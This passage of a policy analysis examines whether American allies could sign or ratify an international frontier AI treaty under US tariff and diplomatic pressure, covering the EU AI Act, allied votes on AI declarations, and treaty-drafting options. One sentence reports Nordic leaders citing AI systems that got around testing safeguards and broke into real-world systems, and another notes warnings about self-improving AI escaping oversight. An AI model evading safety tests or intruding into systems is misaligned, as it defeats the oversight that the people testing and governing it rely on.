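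National digital taxes have also survived in Europe. France, Italy, Spain and Austria kept theirs after Canada gave up its own, and Britain, outside the EU, kept its tax through its 2025 trade deal with Washington. But in March 2026 US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he was considering investigations into such taxes, according to Semafor's *Trump presses ahead with new tariffs* (2026). In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that planned new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

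### The EU's AI law

The 2024 AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is the part of EU law closest to a frontier AI treaty. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission. A reporting treaty would require much the same. In spring 2025 the US mission to the EU objected in writing to the code of practice that spells out these duties. The Commission published the code that July anyway. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

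The duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It had announced no such fine by the start of December. The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that the EU could easily enforce the law against frontier developers, whose home government might retaliate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports his view that such enforcement is politically fragile. He may be right, and the first large fine on an American developer will test his view better than whether the law stays in force.

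The EU has also postponed the same law's "high-risk" duties, which cover AI used in hiring, lending, policing and similar decisions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved them to December 2027. It moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

Pressure for this delay came from within Europe as well as from the United States. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and American technology companies lobbied for a pause. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for one of two years. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on Europe's economy, also called for a pause in September. The technical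 standards that companies would need in order to comply were also badly behind schedule.

The EU's choice of what to delay suggests that European lobbying influenced it more than American pressure did. The EU delayed the high-risk duties, which fall largely on banks, employers and manufacturers, many of them European. The duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on American developers, and the EU let its power to fine them begin on time. If Washington had been dictating the changes, the EU would more likely have delayed the fines and kept the high-risk duties on schedule. American pressure may have made it easier for the Commission to agree to a delay, but European industry gave it enough reason by itself.

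American officials have also been less hostile to AI rules than their attacks on the EU suggest. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told G7 ministers in December 2025 to avoid "undue regulatory burdens" but added that complete deregulation would not bring the full benefits of AI, according to Fox News' *White House official presses allies to free AI from innovation-killing regulations*. He favoured letting each country set its own rules for particular sectors.

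### The tariff powers Washington still has

In 2025 Trump made most of his tariff threats under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He could impose a tariff within days by declaring an emergency, which did not have to be about trade. He used the act against Brazil partly because its courts were prosecuting his ally Jair Bolsonaro. A president with that power could easily have put a tariff on a country for joining an AI treaty.

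On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. The administration replaced the tariffs it had imposed under the act with a 10 per cent tariff under a law that allows it for only 150 days, and opened investigations to justify longer-lasting ones, according to Mondaq's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity And Production* (2026). Each law it can still use to impose tariffs has conditions.

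| Power | What must happen first | Limit | Use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 122 | The president finds a balance-of-payments problem | 15%, for 150 days unless Congress extends it | 10% on most imports until 24 July |
| Section 232 | The Commerce Department finds that imports threaten national security | No fixed maximum | Cars, steel, aluminium and lumber |
| Section 301 | The Trade Representative investigates and finds an unfair practice that harms American commerce | No fixed maximum | 10 to 12.5% on about 60 trading partners; more proposed in November |
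| Section 338 | The president finds discrimination against American commerce | 50% | Canada |

Section 301 fits a dispute over technology rules best, but it is slow. Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* notes that an investigation of the EU's fines would take months, although Trump could revive an old investigation into digital taxes from his first term. Section 338 is faster. According to MLT Aikins' *New U.S. tariffs on Canadian goods*, the president can act by proclamation, without an investigation or hearing, and no president had done so before the Canadian tariffs.

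The strength of Washington's legal case would depend on what the AI treaty required. If members had to keep untested American models off their markets, the Trade Representative could plausibly argue that they were harming American commerce. If members only had to report incidents, and applied that duty to companies of every nationality, the duty would be hard to call discriminatory. A president could still make that finding and let the courts decide later.

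He could also punish an ally for a different stated reason. The tariffs proposed in November over excess manufacturing capacity cover 14 economies, not just South Korea. The EU and Japan face the same 15 per cent, counting the duties they already pay, with 20 per cent as the alternative, according to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). These tariffs are not yet in force, and hearings start on 25 January 2027. If they survive the expected lawsuits, Washington could threaten an ally with the higher rate without mentioning AI in any legal document. The Supreme Court has made trade threats slower and less flexible, but an ally still has to take them seriously.

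### How the EU could answer

The EU can respond to a US tariff in two ways. If Washington breaks its side of the 2025 deal, the EU can suspend the tariff cuts it granted in that deal, under safeguards the European Parliament insisted on, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*. It can also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023.

That law defines coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Threatening tariffs to keep Germany out of an AI treaty would very probably qualify, since joining a treaty is the kind of sovereign decision the law protects.

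The Commission first examines the case, normally within four months. National governments then decide by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27, with 65 per cent of the population) whether coercion has occurred, and the EU tries to negotiate. If talks fail, the Commission's options include imposing tariffs, shutting American companies out of public contracts, restricting their services and investments, and suspending some of their intellectual property rights. The United States sells more services to Europe than it buys, so these measures could hurt more than a tariff on goods such as bourbon.

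The EU has never used the law. Its best opportunity came in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that supported Denmark over Greenland. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to invoke the law, other governments preferred to wait, and Trump withdrew the threat within days. The prospect of retaliation and falling share prices may each have contributed. Governments that depend on American troops, or whose ministries run on American cloud services, might hesitate to vote for countermeasures. Japan, South Korea and Canada have no comparable law, so they would have to rely on their own tariffs, as Canada did in September.

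### The word Washington wanted

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake, and that American documents would call it "super intelligence". The same day, the State Department bureau for international organisations ordered its diplomats to use the new term, according to Boston 25 News' *US diplomats told to say ‘super intelligence’*.

In October the US Treasury tried to get the term "super intelligence" into a statement by the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), on which Japan, Germany and Canada sit. American officials suggested they would insist on it, which surprised some of the other members, according to CNA's *US Treasury pushes global partners to rename AI as 'super intelligence'*. The final statement referred to "advanced intelligence technologies", wording that all the members had agreed on, according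 to The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*.

The allies did not agree to say "super intelligence," even though it would have done them no harm beyond some embarrassment. But they did give up the ordinary name for AI to get a statement that Washington would accept. Negotiators on an AI treaty could not reach agreement so easily, because Washington objects to the treaty's existence as well as its wording.

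### What this suggests about a treaty

Threats have worked best against measures that had not yet started. Canada had passed its tax but collected nothing, the Korean bill was still in parliament, and the EU's network fees and digital levy were only ideas. A government can drop such a measure before anyone relies on it. The European taxes, the EU's platform laws and Canada's content rules were already in operation when Washington threatened them, and they survived. The type of measure seems to matter less, since Canada abandoned a digital tax and France kept one.

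An ally's dependence on trade with the United States also affects whether it gives in. Canada sent 72 per cent of its goods exports there in 2025, while the EU sells most of its exports elsewhere and can retaliate as a bloc. That helps explain why Canada gave in over a tax that France kept, although Canada later refused to give in over streaming despite this dependence.

A treaty would be most vulnerable between signature and ratification, when a government can still back out easily. Allies differ in how much law they would have to change before ratifying. For EU members, a reporting treaty would largely repeat duties that American developers already have under the AI Act. Other allies have less existing law to build on. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that outside the EU none of the twenty jurisdictions requires model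 developers to carry out evaluations. Canada or Japan would probably need new legislation, and Washington could threaten them while their parliaments were considering it.

Past disputes are a weaker guide to how hard Washington would push against an AI treaty. Its tariff threats have mostly been about money and market power, and it has not yet threatened a tariff over an AI safety rule. A reporting treaty would cost American companies far less than the Google fine did, so they would have little reason to ask for tariffs. An administration that tolerates the EU's incident-reporting rules could still fight a treaty requiring the same reports, however, because it objects to global rules in particular. A limits treaty could cost American companies more than any digital tax.

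## What allies have signed and refused on AI since 2025

Since early 2025, American allies have had to decide whether to support several international texts on AI that Washington stayed out of or opposed. Almost none of them is binding, so signing commits an ally to little and is weak evidence that it would ratify a treaty. A refusal may be stronger evidence, because a government that won't sign a declaration is unlikely to ratify anything stricter soon.

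| Text | Binding? | United States | Japan | South Korea | Canada | Germany | France | UK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Refused | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Council of Europe AI convention, open since September 2024 | Yes, once ratified | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Signed | No known signature | Signed | Through the EU | Through the EU | Signed |
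| UN vote on the scientific panel, February 2026 | No | Voted against | Probably for | Probably for | Probably for | Probably for | Probably for | Probably for |
| Military AI summit document, February 2026 | No | Left unsigned | Unclear | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | No | Left unsigned; opposes the institution it proposes | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
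| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | No | Took part, left unsigned | Took part, did not sign | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Signed | Took part, did not sign |

### The earlier texts

France and India hosted the February 2025 summit that produced the Paris statement. According to ZDNet Korea's *파리 AI 정상회의, 美·英 불참에 '얼룩'*, 58 countries adopted it, along with the EU and the African Union's commission. The statement calls for safe, trustworthy and inclusive AI and for better coordination of AI governance, but it is too general to require anything of its signatories. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports that the United States refused to sign and that Vice-President Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation". Canada signed, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. The Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists South Korea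 as a signatory, and Japan also signed.

Britain was the only ally in the table to refuse. Its government said it signed only what it judged to be in the national interest, and complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and national security. An industry figure quoted by ZDNet Korea thought Britain's real aim was to improve relations with Washington. That is plausible, since Prime Minister Keir Starmer was due to visit Trump about two weeks later, but Britain's objections to the text were also reasonable.

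The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding text in the table, and Washington helped to write it. The Biden administration, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Japan and Canada followed in February 2025, after Trump had returned to office. Its rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law do not cover national defence, and each government can choose how to apply them to private companies, a flexibility that American negotiators had wanted. The Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it. Japan and Canada were therefore willing to sign a binding AI treaty that Washington was losing interest in, but the treaty requires little of American companies.

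At the UN, allies voted against the United States on AI. The General Assembly had agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Associated Press reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, so it is likely but not certain that every country in the table did. It was easy to defy Washington on this issue because the panel can only write reports.

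Allies find it harder to break with Washington on military AI, because their forces have to operate with American ones. Since 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea have led a series of summits on responsible military use of AI. More than 60 countries endorsed the outcome of each of the first two. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not, according to *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), a comment for the Japan Institute of International Affairs. News reports listed Canada, Germany, France, Britain and South Korea among the 35.

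Ariga thinks many governments held back because they feared accepting limits that their rivals would not. Some were also unsure where their relationship with the United States or China was heading, and did not want to endorse principles that might later put them at odds with either. She does not name these governments, but her account is some of the best evidence that worry about Washington can stop states from signing even a voluntary text, at least one about weapons.

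Broad support is easier to get when Washington signs. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed the non-binding declaration from the Indian AI summit that same month.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published a short joint appeal. Stubb and Støre cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text and the first signatories.

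They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and let qualified outsiders examine their models. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds of capability. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

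The requests on testing and incidents resemble the terms of a reporting treaty, and the institution resembles one that an inspection treaty would create. The leaders did not ask for a cap on development or, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes, for a slowdown. The call also commits them to little. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds, so governments would have to negotiate both, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. A leader could sign the call, explore the idea of an inspection body, and then reject it.

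The signatories still knew Washington did not want what they were asking for, because a year earlier at the UN, Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries belong to NATO: Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye. Australia also signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Britain, France and Japan among the major AI powers that did not sign. South Korea did not sign either. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU's 27 governments, most of which did not sign. Latvia's signature came from its president, who does not lead the government.

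Other leaders could sign later. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still counted 20 countries and the EU as signatories and called Britain "noticeably absent". Japan, South Korea, Britain and France are not known to have signed since.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

France had spent months trying to get the G7 to act together on frontier AI. At the June summit in Evian, President Macron urged members to cooperate on regulating the most advanced systems, according to an Associated Press report carried by WGAU (2026). The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, then held two ministerial meetings in September and October. She wanted a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents.

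Le Hénanff failed because of US opposition. She told the French Senate that Washington would not join a statement with the other six G7 members and had asked to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico report. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about needless bureaucracy. On 20 October France, as G7 president, published a summary in its own name that mentioned the proposed group but did not commit the other members.

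Her account suggests that Japan and Britain would have joined if the Americans had. But the other six did not set up the group without Washington, although they could have done so under another name. France planned to raise the idea again in December.

Meanwhile, Macron tried a looser format. On 9 November he brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, and presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the Élysée, as reported in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the leaders of eight other countries took part: Britain, Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part.

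Six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

According to the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to hold everyone involved in AI accountable, and to build systems for sharing information and early warnings. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Evaluators would look for both loss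 of control and malicious use, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration is close to a voluntary version of a reporting treaty, and it does not ask for an international institution. Far fewer countries signed it than signed the September call, although its terms should have been easier for a cautious ally to accept. Only nine countries' leaders took part, so many governments may never have had to decide whether to sign.

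### Why Japan did not sign

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part in the Paris meeting and agreed with much of what France wanted. In a statement reproduced by ASCII.jp (2026), she called cyberattacks and loss of control new security challenges that crossed borders and required international cooperation. She said Japan shared the aim of making frontier AI safe and would cooperate more on assessing risks and exchanging information. But she said there could be various approaches, including to oversight, and that governments should discuss them further.

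Japan appears not to have endorsed the resulting statement. Global News reported that it had, but Japan is not among the signatories that the French and Canadian governments announced. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said on 10 November that Japan was still considering its response in light of international discussion and should not prejudge any particular approach for now.

Japan refused even though it had signed the Paris statement of February 2025 without the United States. One possible reason is that Japan has its own project, the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan launched it in 2023 while chairing the G7, and it produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that the process already served as a common basis for AI governance and that she would encourage other countries to use it. When she met Macron in April 2026, the two leaders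 agreed to promote international governance in line with the process, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Macron also supported her plan for an AI summit in Japan.

A government that hopes to host the next big summit may not want to endorse someone else's framework just beforehand. The Hiroshima process can't be the whole explanation, because France and Canada helped create it as G7 members and both signed the Paris Call.

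Japan's approach to regulation may also have mattered. Takaichi said the government was reviewing its lenient 2025 AI law to deal with new problems. Signing a text about accountability and common evaluation could have limited the government's options before it finished the review. This explanation fits Kihara's words best. But the text was voluntary, and Canada signed it despite having no general AI law to constrain its companies. Japanese business was not united against it either, since the Tokyo developer Sakana AI signed.

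Short notice may partly explain why Japan did not sign. Kihara said that France had announced the meeting only late in the previous week, Jiji Press reports, though he was explaining why Takaichi had attended, not why Japan had not signed. That left Japanese ministries very little time to agree on a position. But the declaration remained open, so short notice would explain a delay better than a lasting refusal. Critics at home had attacked Takaichi for missing an evening G7 video conference on 2 October, which may have made her more willing to take part in this meeting.

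Neither Takaichi nor Kihara mentioned Washington in the reported remarks, but a wish not to irritate it could have contributed. Japan signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration six days later, and worsening relations with China had made it even more dependent on the United States than in early 2025. If that wish did contribute, Japan was probably guessing how Washington felt, since the United States had sent its treasury secretary to the same meeting and two of the biggest American AI developers had signed.

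Le Hénanff's account of the G7 talks suggests a narrower explanation, that Tokyo may simply prefer AI agreements that include the United States, its protector. Japan seems to have been willing to test models and share incident data in a group that included the United States, but unwilling a few weeks later to promise something similar without it. Japan would then be reluctant to join an AI treaty that Washington rejected, even if Washington made no threats.

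### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's absence is harder to interpret, because its government does not seem to have explained it. Seoul signed the 2025 Paris statement and helped start the military AI summits. In September 2025 President Lee Jae Myung chaired a Security Council debate on AI and said it was "time to explore new governance structures" for the threats AI posed, according to TRT World's *South Korea calls on UNSC, global community to unite*. Støre and Stubb asked for something very close to this a year later.

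By then Lee had strong reasons to avoid another dispute with Trump. Trump had cut short the allies' summer exercise in August, and South Korea still had to make the investment it had promised in its trade deal. Fear of Washington could plausibly explain why Lee did not sign in September, but this is a guess. Nobody has reported whether Støre and Stubb invited him to sign, or whether Macron invited him in November. South Korea is not on the French list of participants, so we can't say it refused the Paris Call the way Japan did.

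Canada signed both texts during its worst trade dispute with the United States in decades. Carney signed the September call 13 days after Canada imposed its own tariffs on American goods. In a later speech at Chatham House, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI together.

Canada was less cautious than its dependence on American trade would suggest. This may be because relations with Washington were already so bad that a declaration could hardly make them much worse, and because Canadian voters were unlikely to reward deference to Trump. Canada also had its own reasons to care about AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI risks, works in Montreal, and both his organisation LawZero and the Toronto developer Cohere supported the Paris Call. Carney has not had to get an AI treaty through parliament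 while Washington was threatening Canadian exports, so his signatures don't show whether he could.

### Does dependence explain who signed?

Reliance on American protection does not explain which allies signed the September call. If it did, the most exposed allies would have stayed out and the safest ones would have signed.

Leaders of Estonia and Latvia signed the September 2026 call, although both countries border Russia and could not defend themselves for long without help. Eleven months earlier, after heavy American lobbying, both had abstained in the UN vote on the US embargo against Cuba. Australia also signed the call, though it relies on the United States for protection against China and is counting on American nuclear-powered submarines. So did Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye, three of the five countries thought to host American nuclear bombs. Bahrain, which hosts the headquarters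 of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, signed both the September call and the Paris Call.

France has its own nuclear weapons and depends less on the United States than almost any other ally, but it did not sign in September. Two days later it convened the Security Council meeting on AI risks, and in November it launched its own declaration, so it was not staying silent on AI to please Washington.

The evidence is mixed. Lithuania, Poland and Romania are about as exposed to Russia as Estonia and Latvia, and they did not sign. But Belgium, Italy and Portugal, which are much further from Russia, did not sign either.

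The organisers' connections explain the list of signatories better. Finland and Norway belong to a group of eight Nordic and Baltic countries that often act together. Six of the eight signed the call, and Sweden, one of the two that did not, had held a general election eight days earlier. Of NATO's other 23 members, excluding the United States, only five signed. Germany and the Baltic states did not take part in the November meeting, which France organised. Many allies may therefore have not signed only because they got no invitation, got it late, or did not think the text worth the effort.

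Dependence on the United States may still have affected Japan and South Korea, which are closer to their main threats than Australia is and had more unresolved tariff and investment issues with Washington. But the signatures of Estonia, Latvia and Australia show that heavy military dependence does not by itself stop an ally from calling for AI rules that the American government opposes.

Belonging to American AI groupings did not stop countries from signing the September call either. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed it, and Washington still let them sign the San Francisco Declaration in November.

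### Was there American lobbying?

Reports on the September call and the Paris Call do not describe any American attempt to keep allies from signing, and Washington is not known to have punished a government that signed. The closest known case is its request in the G7 talks to wait for an American assessment. The other six governments then issued no joint statement, but Washington was mainly explaining why it would not join.

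The lack of public reports of lobbying is only weak evidence that there was none. The American paper against the nuclear ban was leaked within weeks, but the cables about cluster munitions took more than two years to become public. A quiet phone call to Tokyo or Seoul might never become public. The Americans tried to change the wording on AI in the IMF statement in October, so they were paying attention to texts of this kind.

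Washington may also have decided that neither declaration was worth opposing. It was included in the Paris meeting, the main commitments were voluntary, and the proposed institution was still only an idea to explore. A vote to open negotiations on a binding AI treaty would probably get as much American attention as the 2016 vote on the nuclear ban, and no ally has yet had to choose under those conditions.

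### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not join either text in 2026, but it does not oppose their contents. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that Britain would lead work on a global agreement on AI. In October his government said it would consider a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain agreed to deepen cooperation on AI security and international governance with Norway, one of the two countries behind the September call (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

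Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. At the Paris meeting, Burnham said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions and offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, Libnanews reports. Like Takaichi, he had his own event to prepare, and signing France's text first might have made it harder to present himself as a broker. The British government does not seem to have given this or any other reason for not signing.

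Burnham set out the plan more fully around the start of December. AI will be at the top of the G20 agenda, and he wants clear controls on how companies develop it, according to El Balad. He warned that advanced systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human direction, and said the world must not let them do so without oversight. He said people should be able to detect when a system goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about the risks they find, and independent experts should test the most advanced models. Burnham has asked the AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards, and he will chair a new committee of ministers on AI.

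Carney welcomed the initiative on 1 December and said Canada was ready to work with Britain and its G20 partners on safeguards that people could trust. He did not promise to join a treaty, and Burnham had not proposed a text.

The G20 appeals to Japan and South Korea because they could discuss AI rules there without joining a group that excludes the United States, their protector. All three countries are members, as is China. South Korea will take over the chair in 2028 and could continue the work. But the G20 normally decides by consensus, so Washington could block or weaken whatever Burnham proposes, much as it did in the G7.

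The G20 does not always follow its consensus rule. In November 2025 the other leaders, including those of Japan, South Korea, Canada, Germany, France and Britain, adopted a summit declaration in Johannesburg even though the United States boycotted the meeting and objected to the declaration. Like the AI texts, the declaration was voluntary, but its adoption suggests that Japan and South Korea find it easier to go ahead without the United States when nearly every other large economy does too.

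## Ways allies could join together, and the objections

Governments that want an AI treaty can make it easier for allies to join by writing it so that joining does less damage to their relations with Washington. They can also try to bring in many allies at once, so that none has to oppose Washington alone. But the provisions that reassure an ally often weaken the treaty, and a group protects its members only while they stay united.

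### Four drafting choices

A defence ministry would probably look first for an exemption for military and intelligence uses. This would remove most of the possible conflict with the alliance, because an ally's forces could keep using AI alongside American forces. The EU's AI Act has such an exemption, but only for systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. "Exclusively" matters because the same general-purpose model can draft a hospital's letters and plan an air force's supply flights. If a treaty exempted every model that an army used, a developer could escape it with one defence contract, but if only the army's use were exempt, the developer would still have to test the model and report accidents in its own laboratory. Even the narrower exemption would keep accidents in military hands secret, and those could be among the worst. Under a limits treaty,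 a government could also train a model above the cap by calling it a defence project.

An interoperability clause, like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, would let members keep working with states that had not joined. Their soldiers could use American systems without putting their governments in breach of the treaty, and their companies could keep selling lithography machines and memory chips to American customers. A treaty that required reporting would hardly need the clause. In a treaty that limited AI training, the clause would remove most of the treaty's effect outside members' borders, because Dutch machines and Korean memory would still supply training runs that both countries had banned at home.

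Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, take the opposite approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would halt dangerous advances until developers could proceed safely. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. The treaty would also deny non-members advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. If the Netherlands joined and the United States did not, the Dutch company ASML could no longer ship its chipmaking machines to the United States.

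A standing invitation to Washington would weaken the treaty least. It could include the right to join at any time, an observer's seat, and recognition of American safety tests as equivalent to the members' own. The invitation would mainly reduce the strain on an ally's relations with Washington, because the ally could say that the treaty was not directed against the United States. That might matter most to Japan, which seems to prefer AI agreements that include the United States.

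Members might weaken the text to keep the invitation attractive to Washington. The states that wanted a landmine ban refused to make such concessions in Oslo in 1997, and some Canadians doubt that concessions would achieve much on AI. Experts and policymakers at a closed meeting in Ottawa worried that the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Washington could also join later and then block decisions if the treaty required consensus.

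Finally, the duties could grow in stages. MIRI recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing ways to verify compliance, and adding firm commitments gradually. Governments took a similar approach to protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mostly required them to cooperate on research and exchange information, and the Montreal Protocol two years later required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. An ally could accept the light duties while Trump was in office and decide on heavier ones once it depended less on Washington or Washington had changed its mind.

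If AI advances quickly, a treaty built in stages may still have only its light duties when members need the heavy ones. Stages could also confirm the fear of Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that modest cooperation will "drift" towards global governance. Members could address this by requiring a new ratification for every stage, but then any of them could stop after the first. MIRI prefers speed, and its proposed treaty would let a technical body change the limits on computing power immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the members' council objected. A parliament already under American pressure would find that very hard to accept.

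### Why joining as a group might help

The case for joining together is that Washington can bully one country much more easily than a group. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that a superpower might use export controls or cloud monopolies against a single middle power, but that a bloc would be too large a market and research base "to browbeat".

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one ally joins a treaty alone and faces a 60 per cent chance that Washington will impose a penalty costing the ally $10 billion. Its expected loss is $6 billion. Now suppose fifteen allies join together. The chance that Washington responds is still 60 per cent, but it has the time and political support to punish only three of them, each equally likely to be chosen. Each ally then has a 12 per cent chance of the same penalty, and its expected loss falls to $1.2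 billion.

The calculation depends on Washington not being able to punish every ally that joins. That is realistic for troop withdrawals, since the United States would lose bases in one country after another, but less realistic for tariffs. The duties that the Trade Representative proposed in November 2026 cover 14 economies, and the president could write an order against 15 treaty members nearly as easily as against one. Each ally's expected loss would then be $6 billion again, although American importers would pay more and the members could retaliate together.

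Europe's joint stand against Trump's tariff threats over Greenland is the best recent example of a group making a threat riskier for the country behind it. Trump stopped trying to own the island and settled for a stronger security pact, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. But according to the same article, middle powers have been feeble more often than defiant. European governments were also defending a neighbour's territory, and it is hard to imagine them taking the same risks for a rule about incident reports.

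### When Washington singles out one ally or offers a side deal

Joining as a group helps an ally much less if Washington is likely to single it out. In the illustration, suppose Washington punishes only one ally and everyone knows which. That ally's expected loss is $6 billion however many others join, while the other fourteen risk nothing. Canada and South Korea would be obvious targets, because each already has a trade dispute with Washington and neither has the EU's power to retaliate.

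Members could promise to respond together if Washington punished one of them. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* suggests agreements in which willing countries coordinate their response to unilateral tariffs, much as NATO members promise to defend one another. The EU's anti-coercion law offers something like this, but only to EU members. For a wider pact to work, if Washington punished Seoul, a German government would have to put tariffs on American goods and risk American tariffs in return. That threat might deter Washington, but only if it believed Berlin would follow through.

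Washington would give up less by offering side deals than by imposing penalties, and the deals would attract less attention. It could offer one government a lower tariff or early access to new models in return for staying out of the treaty. Britain would also have an existing arrangement to protect, because its AI Security Institute tests some American models before release. If one ally accepted such an offer, the others would want the same. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* describes a small example from the EU. In September 2026, France pressed the other members to lift sanctions on a Russian who was politically useful to it. Luxembourg then demanded the same for another Russian, and the EU lifted sanctions on both.

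A treaty can be written to take effect only after enough states ratify it, so that no ally has to take on its duties alone. But Washington could still see who had signed, and would have the whole waiting period to approach them one by one.

Middle powers also want different things. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) predicts that they will form shifting groups around particular projects, and warns that both superpowers may try to thwart these groups. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told GZERO Media that such groups are more likely to succeed when they choose a narrow issue and avoid directly confronting the United States or China. In July 2026, for instance, ten European countries, including France, Germany and Britain, started a joint project to defend against ballistic missiles.

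### What the proposals would require of allies

The most demanding proposal for a treaty without Washington comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. They want middle powers to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, even if neither superpower agrees at first. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, members would together impose tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to self-defence.

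The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together have more than a quarter of world GDP at market exchange rates, but less than a tenth of the population. They would need India or several other large countries to join, which would make the coalition different from the ones American allies usually form.

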